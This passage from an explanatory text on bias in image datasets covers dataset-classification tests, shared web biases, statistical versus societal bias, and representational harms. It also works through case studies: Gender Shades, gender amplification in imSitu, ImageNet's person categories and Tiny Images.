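But grouping can also miss real differences in content. Suppose two datasets each contain equal numbers of dogs and cars, but one shows them all indoors and the other all outdoors. If k-means separates dogs from cars, each group will contain half of each dataset and the score will be 50%, even though anyone could name the dataset from the background. Saleknia and Sabokrou tried every number of groups from two to ten, and the groups never matched the datasets closely. This makes such a simple difference unlikely, but ten groups cannot isolate many small differences spread over thousands of subjects.

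A linear classifier trained on the same DINOv2 features with dataset labels reached 66.9%. Some of this accuracy must come from traces of image size, as the control shows, so 66.9% may overstate the differences in content, while 47.0% probably understates them. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, a classifier given only captions still identified the dataset about two-thirds of the time, and captions cannot carry resizing traces, except perhaps when they mention that a picture is blurred. Differences in content are therefore substantial, though smaller than 84.7% suggests.

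The two studies also found the same differences between the datasets. The pictures that Saleknia and Sabokrou's method grouped correctly were mostly of people, clothes and interiors for CC; products and logos for DataComp; and landscapes, streets and vehicles for YFCC.

### What survives of the earlier results

Liu and He's main finding stands, because networks can tell the datasets apart by patterns that hold for new pictures. Their argument that low-level traces matter little is now much weaker. Shrinking pictures to the same small size may not remove traces of their original sizes, and a network could learn those traces from more data just as it could learn about content. A network's accuracy at naming the dataset a picture came from is therefore not a sound measure of how differently datasets depict the world.

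The evidence from cross-dataset generalisation is less affected, since it does not depend on identifying which dataset an image came from. The performance drops that Torralba and Efros measured still stand, and Liu and He found a similar pattern in newer data. They trained one model on each of six datasets to recognise altered versions of the same picture, then tested every model on all six. On each test set, the model trained on that dataset had the lowest loss. A model trained on an equal mixture of the six, with the same total number of images, had the lowest average loss (1.871, compared with 1.912 for the best single dataset). Differences in image size could have contributed to these gaps, and the task was not object recognition.

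Traces of size can still be a form of bias. In the notation used earlier, they belong to p(x | c, v), the factor for what image results from a given scene and conditions. If pictures in a dataset are systematically smaller or more compressed than those a program will receive, q differs from p, although none of the four named biases quite covers the difference.

Such differences can cause harm when they correlate with particular categories. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) assigned each ImageNet category one of 22 compression settings and applied it to a chosen share of that category's training pictures. The rest got random settings. As the share grew large, the network became worse at recognising objects in the original test pictures, because it had learned to rely on compression.

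Camera settings can provide the same kind of shortcut without any intervention. In Re-LAION, Stojnić and colleagues found that football pictures tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Photographers at real matches stand far from the players, so this difference may not be capture bias. A network may still learn to treat signs of a long lens as evidence of football.

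### Biases that all the datasets share

Better features and better controls cannot fix a more basic limitation of these tests. Suppose a program has to say which of two datasets a picture came from, and each is equally likely. The highest accuracy that any program can achieve is

½ + ½D, where D = ½ × the sum of |q₁(x) − q₂(x)| over all possible images x.

D measures the difference between the two datasets' distributions, q₁ and q₂. The formula does not include p, the distribution of the target world, so the test cannot detect a bias that is equally strong in both datasets.

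Almost all the mugs that Torralba and Efros found on Google had their handles on the right. Suppose that handles in the target world point right half the time, but that 95% of them do so in both datasets, which are otherwise identical. D is then 0 and the best possible accuracy is 50%, so the test detects no bias. If someone then corrects one dataset so that half its handles point each way, D rises to 0.45 and the best possible accuracy to 72.5%. The datasets now look more biased, although one of them has been repaired, and the test cannot show which one.

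The pseudo-datasets are a real example. Liu and He described them as "truly unbiased", which is correct if it means they do not differ from one another. But all three came from YFCC and inherited its surplus of outdoor scenes. A naming test would give the same chance-level result for three random samples of any collection, however unrepresentative.

Cross-dataset generalisation has the same limitation. A program trained only on mugs with handles on the right will do well on any other dataset where the handles are also on the right. Torralba and Efros recognised this problem when they warned that capture bias might be similar across datasets. Zeng and colleagues likewise acknowledged that dataset classification can reveal bias only by comparing several datasets.

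Khosla and colleagues' method would even treat a shared bias as part of the visual world. If every training dataset shows mugs with their handles on the right, a weight that favours such handles reduces the error on all of them. Training could repeat this weight in every bias vector, but putting it in the shared weights also reduces E(w), so training will put it there. Testing on another dataset would reveal the mistake only if that dataset showed mugs differently.

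### Why a stereotype common to the web stays hidden

Most large image datasets now come from the web, so they can easily share its biases in depicting people. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, examined about 80,000 faces from the English and multilingual parts of LAION. The places named in captions differed by language, but the two parts had very similar demographic profiles, with men, white people and adults aged 20 to 39 overrepresented in both. Comparing the parts with each other would have revealed little of this overrepresentation.

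Datasets that are easy to tell apart could still share such a skew, because high accuracy in a naming test means only that they differ in some way, not necessarily in how they show people.

A stereotype is usually an association between two things, such as gender and anger, and researchers can look for it inside a single dataset. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues combined the two parts of LAION and measured associations on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that the two things are unrelated. Men with anger scored 0.42 and women with happiness 0.19. For an expression as rare as anger, the score is

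(share of men among angry faces − share of men among all faces) / (1 − share of men among all faces).

If 60% of all faces are men's, a score of 0.42 means that about 77% of the angry faces are men's (0.6 + 0.42 × 0.4 ≈ 0.77).

Suppose this figure is the same in every web dataset. It then doesn't help a naming program, but a program that recognises expressions can still use a male face as a clue to anger, both on its own test set and on all the others. Its reliance on the stereotype will look like good generalisation in cross-dataset tests. Mixing the datasets, which Liu and He suggested as a simple way to reduce bias, will leave the association as strong as before.

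Models seem to pick up such associations. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to label the apparent gender of people throughout an earlier version of LAION, then counted how often men and women appeared in pictures with particular kinds of caption. A linear formula based on these counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and in Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

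Studying a single dataset has its own problem, because the model used to measure bias may share that bias. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues used two different models to estimate gender and got consistent results, but all their expression labels came from a single model, which is about 66% accurate on a standard test. If that model labels men's faces as angry more readily than women's, it will exaggerate the association between gender and anger, or even create it. A second expression model trained on similar web pictures could make the same mistake, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence that the labels were right.

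Even with perfect labels, the 77% would describe only q. To determine whether it is dataset bias, we would need to know how often men and women look angry in the target world, and we cannot learn that from another collection of web pictures.

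## What social bias is

Suppose someone measured how often men and women look angry in the target world and found that 77% of the angry faces there were also men's. The 77% in the data would then be accurate, so it would not be dataset bias. People could still object to a program that learned from the data to associate men's faces with anger. Their objection would rest on a view of how programs should treat people, which comparing the data with the world cannot confirm or refute.

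### Statistical and societal bias

*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes statistical bias from societal bias in computer predictions for bail and lending, where people call many kinds of problematic data "biased". It defines statistical bias as a systematic mismatch between the data and the world as it currently is. This includes unrepresentative sampling and measurement error, so it covers all four biases in Torralba and Efros's catalogue. Societal bias is a mismatch between the world as it is and the world "as it should and could be". Data can be representative and accurate and still record social arrangements that people have good reason to object to.

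Crime data can have both statistical and societal bias. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, they will make more arrests there for the same conduct, and arrest records will exaggerate the difference in crime, which is a statistical bias. Mitchell and colleagues then suppose that someone could measure crime perfectly. The data would have no statistical bias but would still be biased in a moral sense, because crime rates reflect societal bias, including in what the law defines as a crime.

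*Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) gives the example of redlining, a form of racial discrimination in American housing. Because of redlining, people live in different homes than they otherwise would. An accurate set of photographs of people at home would show that result. If the photographers avoided some neighbourhoods, the set would have statistical bias as well.

With p and q again standing for the target world and the dataset, we can write s for the world as it should be. For the share of pictures that show a particular group,

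q − s = (q − p) + (p − s).

The first bracket is the statistical gap and the second is the societal one.

### Historical bias

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, use "historical bias" to mean much the same thing as societal bias. They define it as a misalignment between the world as it is and the values or objectives that a model should encode. It remains even when sampling and measurement are perfect. In 2018, for example, women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have matched that figure, but Google changed its results to show more women.

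A 2021 revision of the paper, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, applies the term "historical bias" only when a model has harmful results because of the world "as it is or was". An accurate record of an injustice therefore has societal bias in Mitchell and colleagues' sense from the start, but it has historical bias in the 2021 sense only once a model that uses it causes harm.

Because of the words "or was", the definition also covers some statistical bias. A dataset that accurately represents nurses in 1990 may misrepresent nurses today. If the target is today's world, the dataset has a gap between q and p in addition to any social bias from 1990.

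*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) states the moral element most openly. It defines historical bias as occurring when something relevant to the task depends on a sensitive characteristic of people "but in principle it should not". Researchers can measure this dependence, but they need a moral argument to show that it shouldn't exist.

Societal bias is only one source of social bias. A prejudiced labeller can demean a group that society treats well. Faithful data can also disadvantage a group simply because the group is small. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a medical dataset of adults aged 18 to 40, in which pregnant people might make up 5%. There is nothing unjust about that share, but even with perfect sampling, where q equals p, a model has less data about pregnant people and will probably work less well for them.

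### A thousand photographs of nurses

In this example, the target world contains 1,000 photographs of nurses, 800 of which show women, and the standard is equal numbers of women and men. The table gives the two gaps, in percentage points, for four possible datasets.

| Women in the dataset | Gap from the world as it is (80%) | Gap from the equal standard (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | +30 |
| 50% | −30 | 0 |
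| 65% | −15 | +15 |
| 90% | +10 | +40 |

The dataset with 80% women has no statistical gap but is 30 points above the standard. In the dataset with 50% women, the share of women is 30 points lower than in the world, but the dataset meets the standard because this statistical gap of −30 cancels the societal gap of +30 in the formula above.

Because the world is 30 points from the standard, the sizes of a dataset's two gaps always add up to at least 30. When the share of women is between 50% and 80%, any change within that range that shrinks one gap widens the other. Outside that range, moving towards it shrinks both gaps, as when the share of women falls from 90% to 80%.

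The share of women is also only one feature of the pictures. A dataset with 500 women and 500 men could show all the men operating machines and all the women holding patients' hands. It would meet the standard of equal numbers and still stereotype both.

### Disputes over the standard

The example depends on three assumptions: that there is a right share of women among pictures of nurses, that this share is half, and that a dataset ought to show it instead of the real share. People can reasonably reject any of them.

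Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) point out in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* that Mitchell and colleagues never define the world as it should and could be. Defining it requires a theory of justice. Hertweck and colleagues distinguish the potential people are born with from the abilities they later develop, and call the influences on that development "life's bias". They argue that life's bias is not always unjust. If ridicule keeps men out of nursing, many people will consider the 80% figure unjust. If men and women have the same chances and choose differently, others will say that 80% is how the world should be. In that case s is also 80%, and there is no societal gap.

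One reply is that two groups with the same potential would not choose so differently unless something beyond their control had influenced them. This reply relies on luck egalitarianism, the view that inequalities are unjust unless people are responsible for them. Not everyone accepts that view. Hertweck and colleagues mention that parents may give their children an advantage by reading them bedtime stories. Some philosophers hold that this advantage is never unjust, even if the habit is more common in some cultures than in others.

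Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021) review several alternatives to strict equality in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*. Under these theories, a fair distribution is one that gives people what they deserve, makes sure that everyone has enough, puts the worst off first, or equalises opportunities. Opportunities would be equal if men and women had the same real chance of becoming nurses, whatever share of nurses were women, so counting the women in pictures of nurses could not show whether this was the case.

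Kuppler and colleagues also report the "levelling down" objection, that equality can increase without making anyone better off. The dataset's maker could reach 50% by deleting 600 of the 800 pictures of women, leaving 200 of each sex. The objection is stronger for a program in training, which loses 600 examples and gains none, than for someone browsing the pictures, who sees the proportions and might get a fairer impression of who can be a nurse.

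Equal representation is the wrong standard for some subjects. Complete data on breast cancer will include far fewer men than women, because fewer men get the disease. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) therefore treats an imbalance as a warning sign that must be judged in context before anyone calls it an error.

The right standard may also depend on what a program is for. Hellström and colleagues note that a model meant to predict the world as it is should reproduce even people's biased decisions, while one that helps to make decisions may need to follow the world as it should be. For example, a program that estimates the number of male nurses from hospital photographs needs the real share, but a search engine that illustrates careers for schoolchildren might reasonably show men in half of its pictures of nurses.

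Researchers who measure bias also choose between an ideal benchmark, such as equal shares, and a real one. In *Picturing Perceptions*, Khanna, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of faces to 283 American adults and to OpenAI's GPT-5, and asked which person was likely to earn more. Their method allows either kind of benchmark. They used actual earnings, and found that GPT-5 systematically underestimated every group of women. By this benchmark, a model whose answers matched the actual pay gap between men and women would count as unbiased, even if the gap is unjust.

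A legal standard can provide a practical test for discrimination without settling what bias is in theory. Under American guidelines from 1978, an employer may be liable for discrimination if it hires one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of another. For example, if it hired 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the ratio would be 0.7, below the threshold. This rule of thumb applies to hiring and doesn't set a threshold for image datasets, such as photographs of nurses.

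While a claim of dataset bias requires a target world, a claim of social bias requires a named group, a pattern that affects that group, and a standard that the pattern violates.

### Allocative and representational harm

In 2017, Barocas, Crawford, Shapiro and Wallach divided the harms that such patterns cause into two kinds. Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds an opportunity or resource, such as a job or a loan, from a group. Representational harm occurs when a system depicts or describes a group in a way that lowers its standing. Crawford presented the same division in a keynote that year, as Gizmodo reported.

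Suresh and Guttag illustrate the difference between allocative and representational harm with a search engine that disproportionately showed advertisements about criminal records when people searched for African American names. If the advertisements led a lender to turn someone down for a loan, the harm would be allocative. Even if no lender saw them, they would spread a racial stereotype, which is a representational harm.

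Suresh and Guttag suggest that allocative harm gets more attention because researchers can measure it and people more readily recognise it as harm. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a survey of measures used in AI ethics, linked 198 measures to allocative harm and 104 to representational harm. Many were relevant to more than one kind of harm.

In image recognition, representational harm may need more emphasis than allocative harm. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* that vision systems are less likely to cause allocative harm because people do not typically use them to distribute opportunities or resources. This argument is less convincing if a working service counts as a resource, since a door camera that fails to recognise some residents' faces withholds that service from them. Some researchers class such failures separately as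 "quality-of-service" harm, but these failures also fit the definition of allocative harm if that definition covers services.

### Four representational harms in image tagging

Katzman and colleagues study image tagging, in which a program attaches words to a picture to describe what is important in it. Tagging involves choosing what to mention, whereas object recognition aims to list every object. People often encounter the tags, for instance when they search their photographs or when software describes a picture aloud to a blind person. Katzman and colleagues identify four ways tags can help keep a group in an inferior position. They regard all four as harms to the group's standing, which affect its members whether or not they appear in any picture.

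Reifying a group means treating it as natural and fixed, with boundaries that anyone can see. A program that tags every person "man" or "woman" reifies gender, because it is built on the assumption that there are only two genders and that a person's gender is visible in a photograph.

Stereotyping applies an over-general belief about a group. Some systems have tagged female snowboarders as men because they inferred gender from the activity. Some have also tagged female doctors as nurses, and may have inferred the occupation from features such as long hair, which are more common in women. Both errors resemble the shortcut of recognising a horse by the grass.

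Demeaning a group suggests that its members deserve less respect. The best-known case is Google Photos, which applied the tag "gorillas" to a picture of Black people. The tag was offensive because racists have long made that comparison, though neither the word nor the picture would have been offensive alone. A tag can also demean a group through its belongings or customs, as when a program labels a religious group's wedding clothes "costume".

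Erasing occurs when a system fails to recognise a group or things tied to its identity. For example, a program might not tag people wearing hijabs as "person", or might have tags for Christian objects but none for a menorah.

Katzman and colleagues also worry that tagging people by appearance denies them the ability to say who they are. They class this as a harm to individuals that can lead to all four group harms.

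Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) dispute part of this scheme in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*. They study language systems but treat image tags as a form of generated language. They separate what a system does from the effects that follow, and count only stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as things a system does. In their view, reification is a consequence of those three. This account fits a program with only two gender tags, since leaving out everyone else is a form of erasure. It fits less well if a program has a tag for every gender but still assigns them by appearance. Reification is worth keeping as a separate type because such a program would omit nobody and might insult nobody, but would still present gender as something a camera can detect.

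### How a correct tag can harm

Some systems tend to give men tags about their professions and women tags about their appearance. Katzman and colleagues consider this harmful even if every tag is right, because it suggests that men matter for their work and women for their looks.

Accuracy cannot reveal the problem. Suppose a program gives one tag to each of 200 pictures, 100 of smiling male doctors and 100 of smiling female doctors. It tags 80 of the men "doctor" and 20 "smile", and 30 of the women "doctor" and 70 "smile". Every tag is correct, so accuracy is 100% for both groups. But a search for "doctor" will return 80 men and 30 women, so 73% of the results are men although the collection is evenly split.

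There may be no label bias here either. If the task is to predict which words people would choose, and people would choose the same words as the program in the same proportions, then the program's tags match p(y | x).

Correct tags can also harm by what they omit. Katzman and colleagues imagine a picture of women marching for the vote, tagged "people", "walking" and "street". The tags are accurate but leave out that these people were protesting against an injustice they suffered as women.

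### What a dataset can reveal

Researchers can find some of these patterns by inspecting a dataset, but others appear only when a program runs. The examples below come from Katzman and colleagues, who stress that no single method is definitive for any of the four harms.

| Harm | A sign in the dataset | A sign in a running system |
|---|---|---|
| Reifying | The list of tags includes races | The gender tag changes when a person's appearance is altered |
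| Stereotyping | The list includes "boyish" and "girly" | "Doctor" is more accurate for men than for other people |
| Demeaning | The list includes racial slurs | "Human" is more accurate for white people than for others |
| Erasing | The list includes "Bible" but not "Quran" or "Torah" | The system misses a person after someone adds an assistive device to the picture |

Researchers can check for the signs in the middle column with only the list of tags. If they also have the images and labels, they can compare how often each tag is applied to each group. Researchers have found offensive tags in several widely used datasets. But a model trained on a dataset that passes all these checks can still be harmful. It can make a demeaning mistake, such as the one in Google Photos, even if no training picture pairs the same tag with the same group.

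*Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to trace the source of harms in systems that describe pictures in a sentence. It compares four descriptions of the same pictures: people's labels, the system's labels, people's captions and the system's captions. Suppose equal numbers of men and women in the pictures are holding a football. If the system's captions mention the ball more often for men, but people's captions mention it equally often, the difference arose in the system. If people's captions also mention it more often for men, the system may have learned the difference from similar captions.

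This comparison shows where a difference appears but doesn't fully explain it. The system might overlook footballs in pictures of women because few of its training pictures showed women playing football, even if people captioned every picture fairly. The fault would then come from the data, although it first appeared in the system's output.

A dataset of faces usually leads to allocative harm, such as someone being refused a job, only when a person uses a model to make or inform a decision. That person may use the model in a way its makers did not intend. Suresh and Guttag call this deployment bias, and give the example of a judge who interprets a risk score in an unexpected way.

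Some representational harms also occur outside both the data and the output. Corvi and colleagues discuss whether a system's descriptions of a group could make members of that group less able to take part in public debate. To test this, researchers would probably have to study how people behave over time under different experimental conditions.

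## Four cases that test the boundary

When a recognition program treats a group of people badly, one can check whether dataset bias is the cause by asking what would happen if someone removed only that bias. The answer differs among four of the best-documented cases.

### Error rates in Gender Shades

In 2017 several companies sold programs that guess whether a face is male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested whether the programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ worked equally well for everyone.

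Buolamwini and Gebru began with two collections of faces that researchers already used for testing. IJB-A, a US government benchmark, showed 500 public figures and was meant to be geographically diverse. Adience, a gender classification benchmark, had 2,194 people whose photographs were clear enough to label. Buolamwini and Gebru sorted the people by the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to divide skin into six types, and called the first three types "lighter" and the last three "darker".

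Both collections contained few darker-skinned women, so "Gender Shades" introduced a third, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB). It consists of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries with many women in parliament. The table gives the percentage of people in each collection who belong to each group.

| Collection | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
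|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-A | 4.4 | 16.0 | 20.2 | 59.4 |
| Adience | 7.4 | 6.4 | 44.6 | 41.6 |
| PPB | 21.3 | 25.0 | 23.3 | 30.3 |

Like ObjectNet, PPB is a controlled test, not a sample of the world's faces. It has enough people in each group to measure error rates for each group separately. The next table shows the percentage of each group that the programs misclassified.

| Program | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
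|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

These error rates are best read as the share of each group that the program got wrong, because the totals add up only on that reading. The paper instead defines them as one minus the "positive predictive value", or precision.

All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women, who made up about a fifth of PPB but accounted for at least 61% of each program's errors. Dark skin alone does not explain this, because Face++ was as accurate for darker men as for lighter men. It misclassified about 93 of 271 darker women as men, but only two of 318 darker men as women. A program that tends to output "male" when its confidence is low would produce this pattern.

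The older benchmarks would have hidden much of the problem. If Microsoft's program had the same error rate for each group on a test with IJB-A's mixture of people, its overall error would be

0.044 × 20.8 + 0.160 × 6.0 + 0.202 × 1.7 + 0.594 × 0.0 ≈ 2.2%,

about a third of its error on PPB. For IBM the same calculation gives 5.1% instead of 12.1%.

Selection bias in the test sets therefore made the programs look better than they were. Selection bias in the training data may plausibly have caused the errors, but the study could not test this because the companies did not disclose what data they had used. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might go along with facial shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

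Gender Shades also tested whether the photographs caused the errors, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. It repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent in light, pose and resolution and the members of parliament had a wide range of skin types. The programs misclassified 24% to 36% of the darker-skinned women there and none of the lighter-skinned women. The South African set has only about 27 lighter-skinned women, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. Differences between countries therefore can't be the whole explanation, though the test doesn't rule out capture bias from cameras that record dark faces with less detail.

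The companies later changed their programs and substantially reduced the error gaps, especially for darker-skinned women, according to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), which cites a 2019 follow-up by Raji and Buolamwini. This shows that the gaps were avoidable, but it doesn't show that new training data closed them.

More recent evidence comes from face detection, the task of finding faces in a picture. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) added labels for apparent ethnicity and sex to 16,256 images from a standard benchmark. About 71% of the labels were for white people. The researchers trained YOLOv5, an older but widely used detector, which was notably worse at finding Black people's faces. When they left one ethnic group at a time out of the training data, leaving out Black people increased the differences between groups the most.

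That experiment changed the data and kept the type of model the same, so it is direct evidence that the make-up of the training data affects whom a service works for. But it tested only one detector, with labels from one person, and it doesn't measure how well today's programs classify gender.

If selection bias caused the errors reported in Gender Shades, adding suitable pictures of darker-skinned women should reduce them, along with the harm of a service that works badly for one group. This case best fits LeCun's view of prejudice as statistical bias that affects people. But even equal accuracy would not remove other harms, such as the exclusion of anyone who is neither a man nor a woman. Buolamwini and Gebru also cite an investigation of 100 American police departments, which found that African Americans were more likely than others to be stopped by police and subjected to face recognition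 searches. A more accurate program would produce fewer false matches in those searches, but it would not change whom the police chose to search for.

### Cooking in imSitu

Better data might have removed most of the disparity that Gender Shades measured. In the next case, a program amplified a skew that was already in the data.

In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied two datasets, imSitu and COCO. Each imSitu picture has labels for an activity, such as cooking, and for the roles in it, such as the tool and the "agent", the person doing the activity. They kept 212 activities that people do, which left about 60,000 pictures. From COCO they used 66 kinds of object that often appear with people. COCO doesn't record gender, so they took it from each picture's five captions and discarded pictures whose captions mentioned both a man and a woman.

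They measured the skew of an activity with a bias score,

b(activity, man) = pictures with a man as agent / pictures with a man or a woman as agent.

A score of 0.5 means equal numbers of men and women. In imSitu, 64.6% of the activities leaned towards men, and in nearly half of all activities at least 70% of the people were of one gender. In COCO, 86.6% of the objects leaned towards men. Kitchen objects such as knives, forks and spoons were among the exceptions.

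Zhao and colleagues then trained a program on each dataset and calculated the same scores from its answers on new pictures. Many of the scores became more extreme. The new pictures came from the same source, so the scores would have stayed about the same if the program had only copied the skew. These are three of the imSitu examples.

| Activity | Men's share in training | Men's share in the program's answers |
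|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 33% | 16% |
| Serving | 40.2% | 12.2% |
| Tuning | 87.8% | 100% |

For cooking, women's share rose from 67% in the training pictures to 84% in the program's answers, or from about two women for every man to more than five. The paper's abstract describes this as a disparity that grew from 33% to 68%. These are the approximate gaps between women's and men's shares (67 − 33 and 84 − 16), so the gap doubled.

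Part of the reason is that a program gets more answers right by exaggerating the imbalance. Suppose the person's gender is easy to see in half of the cooking pictures, and the program always gets those right. The other half show little more than hands and a pan. The program does best on these by always answering "woman", which is right 67% of the time. Answering "woman" for a random 67% of them and "man" for the rest would be right only 0.67² + 0.33², or about 56%, of the time. A program trained for accuracy will therefore answer "man" only in the clear half, so men will make up 0.5 × 33%, or 16.5%, of its answers.

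This is very close to the 16% that Zhao and colleagues measured, but they did not measure how many pictures were unclear, and other mistakes could have the same effect. They calculated the second score from all the pictures the program called "cooking", not from all the pictures of cooking. If the program mistook a woman washing up for a cook, or a man at a barbecue for a gardener, women's share would also rise. The program got both the activity and a role right only about 24% of the time, so such mistakes were common.

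The skew grew by an average of 5.0 percentage points across all the activities, and by 7.2 points for activities that were already at least 70% one gender. For objects in COCO, the average increase was 3.6 points. Amplification occurred for 46% of the activities and 66% of the objects, so the averages partly reflect large increases in some of them. The scores for single activities are also uncertain, because there were only about 50 new pictures per activity.

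To reduce amplification, Zhao and colleagues adjusted the program's answers after training. They compared men's share of each activity in the answers for all the test pictures with men's share in the training data. Where the two differed by more than 5 points, they slightly changed the scores for "man" and "woman" and recomputed the answers, for up to 100 rounds. Average amplification on the test pictures fell by 40.5% for imSitu and 47.5% for COCO, and accuracy hardly changed (from 24.14% to 24.01% for imSitu). Men's share of cooks rose from 16% to 20%. Because the method aims for the share in the training data, complete success would have raised it only to 33%.

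It is unclear whether either dataset has dataset bias in this respect. imSitu has selection bias if men do more than a third of the cooking that people see, but Zhao and colleagues did not compare the dataset with the world. COCO may also have label bias, because they counted a picture only if someone had written "man" or "woman" in a caption, and people may be more or less likely to mention gender when it surprises them.

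Suppose, however, that men really do a third of the cooking. Then imSitu's share is accurate, there is no selection bias to correct, and the program still reports half as many male cooks as there are. In the example with the hands and the pan, amplification disappears only if the training pictures show equal numbers of men and women, because then neither answer is more likely than the other. Training pictures that match the real world would meet this condition only for activities that men and women already do equally often.

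The errors also harm more than one group. Most of them are pictures of men that the program labels as women. But labeling five out of six cooks as women also strengthens a stereotype about women, even though the program labels most of the women correctly.

### The person categories in ImageNet

The first two cases concern how many people of each kind appear in the pictures and what programs learn from them. In ImageNet, the list of categories was itself a problem. The version with 1,000 categories has only three for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The full dataset had 21,841 categories, 2,832 of them for people. Yang, Qinami and colleagues, some of whom belonged to the team that had built ImageNet, audited all 2,832 in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019).

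The categories came from WordNet, a database begun in the 1980s to map English words, not to list things to recognise in images. In 2009, ImageNet's makers removed the categories that WordNet's definitions marked as offensive, but many other offensive categories remained. For the audit, 12 graduate students read each category's name and definition and labelled it offensive, sensitive or safe. Offensive categories included slurs and profanity. Sensitive categories were those that could offend if misapplied, including those for religion, nationality and sexual orientation. The students were instructed not to label a category safe if they were in doubt.

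Online workers then rated each safe category from 1 to 5 for how easily it called up a mental picture. Yang and colleagues recommended using only categories that scored at least 4. "Rock star" scored 4.86, "job candidate" 2.64 and "hobbyist" 1.20.

| Group | Categories | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| All person categories | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Offensive or sensitive | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
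| Remaining | 158 | 133,697 |

The non-visual categories show how label bias and selection bias can combine. Nobody can tell from an ordinary photograph whether someone is a philanthropist, so any label is mostly a guess. Yet ImageNet had pictures for many such words, because search engines return the most distinctive pictures they have and labellers tend to answer "yes". In Yang and colleagues' example, most pictures for "Bahamian" showed people in traditional costumes that Bahamians wear only on special occasions.

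Correcting the selection bias in the category "Bahamian" would require adding pictures of Bahamians in everyday clothes. The pictures would then be more representative, but they would no longer contain anything that reliably distinguishes Bahamians from other people. A program might use skin colour instead. Correcting the bias would therefore show that the category should not be in an image dataset at all.

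High accuracy can conceal this problem. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on 143 of the safe categories. It did better on the easily pictured ones (63.8% against 53.0%), but accuracy was only weakly related to ease of picturing. The category "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, scored only 2.5 for ease of picturing, yet the classifier was right 89% of the time. Many of the pictures showed ancient objects and no people, and their colours and shapes were easy to recognise. The category would therefore have ranked among the better ones in a test on pictures from the same source.

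When a dataset labels people with slurs, the problem lies in the list of possible labels rather than in the pictures. A task needs this list before anyone can say which label a picture should have. If the list includes a slur, a dataset could apply it exactly as the people who use the word would. The dataset would then have no label bias for the task of predicting their words, but it would still demean the people in the pictures. The only way to fix this is to remove the slur from the list.

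Yang and colleagues also checked who appeared in 139 of the remaining categories, using 100 pictures from each. On average, only 6.2% of the skin colour labels were "dark". The categories with many dark-skinned people mostly matched stereotypes, such as "rapper" (66.4%) and "basketball player" (34.5%). "First lady" reached 51.9% because most of its pictures showed Michelle Obama. That figure might accurately reflect what was on the web when ImageNet's makers collected the pictures, and it doesn't match a stereotype, so a skew in skin colour alone does not establish dataset bias or social bias.

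ImageNet's makers released a new version in 2021 without the 2,674 rejected categories and their roughly one million pictures. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) found that 25,593 pictures from removed categories were still in the dataset under other labels, since a picture could belong to several categories. Some pictures from the "lover" category, for example, were now labelled only "bosom". The category "model" consisted almost entirely of sexualised pictures of women, many of them pornographic. The graduate students had judged categories by their words and definitions, so a category with a harmless name could pass even if its pictures were demeaning.

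Luccioni and Crawford also object to the second filter, because a word can be easy to picture even when a photograph can't show that it applies. "Daughter" got a perfect score of 5, but a picture of a woman does not show whose daughter she is. Yang and colleagues had noticed this problem but kept the score because psychologists had a tested method for measuring it. Luccioni and Crawford go further and argue that nobody should assign identities to people from pictures without their consent. That argument is strongest for categories such as "stranger" and weakest for ones such as "skier", which describe what a person is visibly doing.

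The new version also had little effect on practice. Luccioni and Crawford surveyed 65 widely available models, 20 of which came out after its release, but only one used it. The others used the 2011 version or variants of it, including copies that Google and Microsoft made for themselves.

### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

Torralba, Rob Fergus and William Freeman created another dataset that used WordNet, 80 Million Tiny Images, and published it in 2008. It contained about 79 million colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels. A program entered nouns from WordNet into image search engines and saved each result under the noun used to find it. Unlike ImageNet's makers, they did not pay people to check whether the pictures matched the words.

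Tiny Images was one of the twelve datasets in the 2011 naming game. It was not among the six used to test cross-dataset generalisation, so Torralba and Efros did not measure how well programs trained on it worked on other datasets. They did comment on automatic collection, the method used for Tiny Images, writing that datasets gathered this way fared better on selection bias than those collected by hand.

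The reasoning is sound as far as selection bias goes. A researcher who picks pictures by hand will favour some over others, and using a program to save every search result avoids that bias, although the search engine's bias remains. But automatic collection also removed the chance that someone looking at the pictures and words would notice a slur and object.

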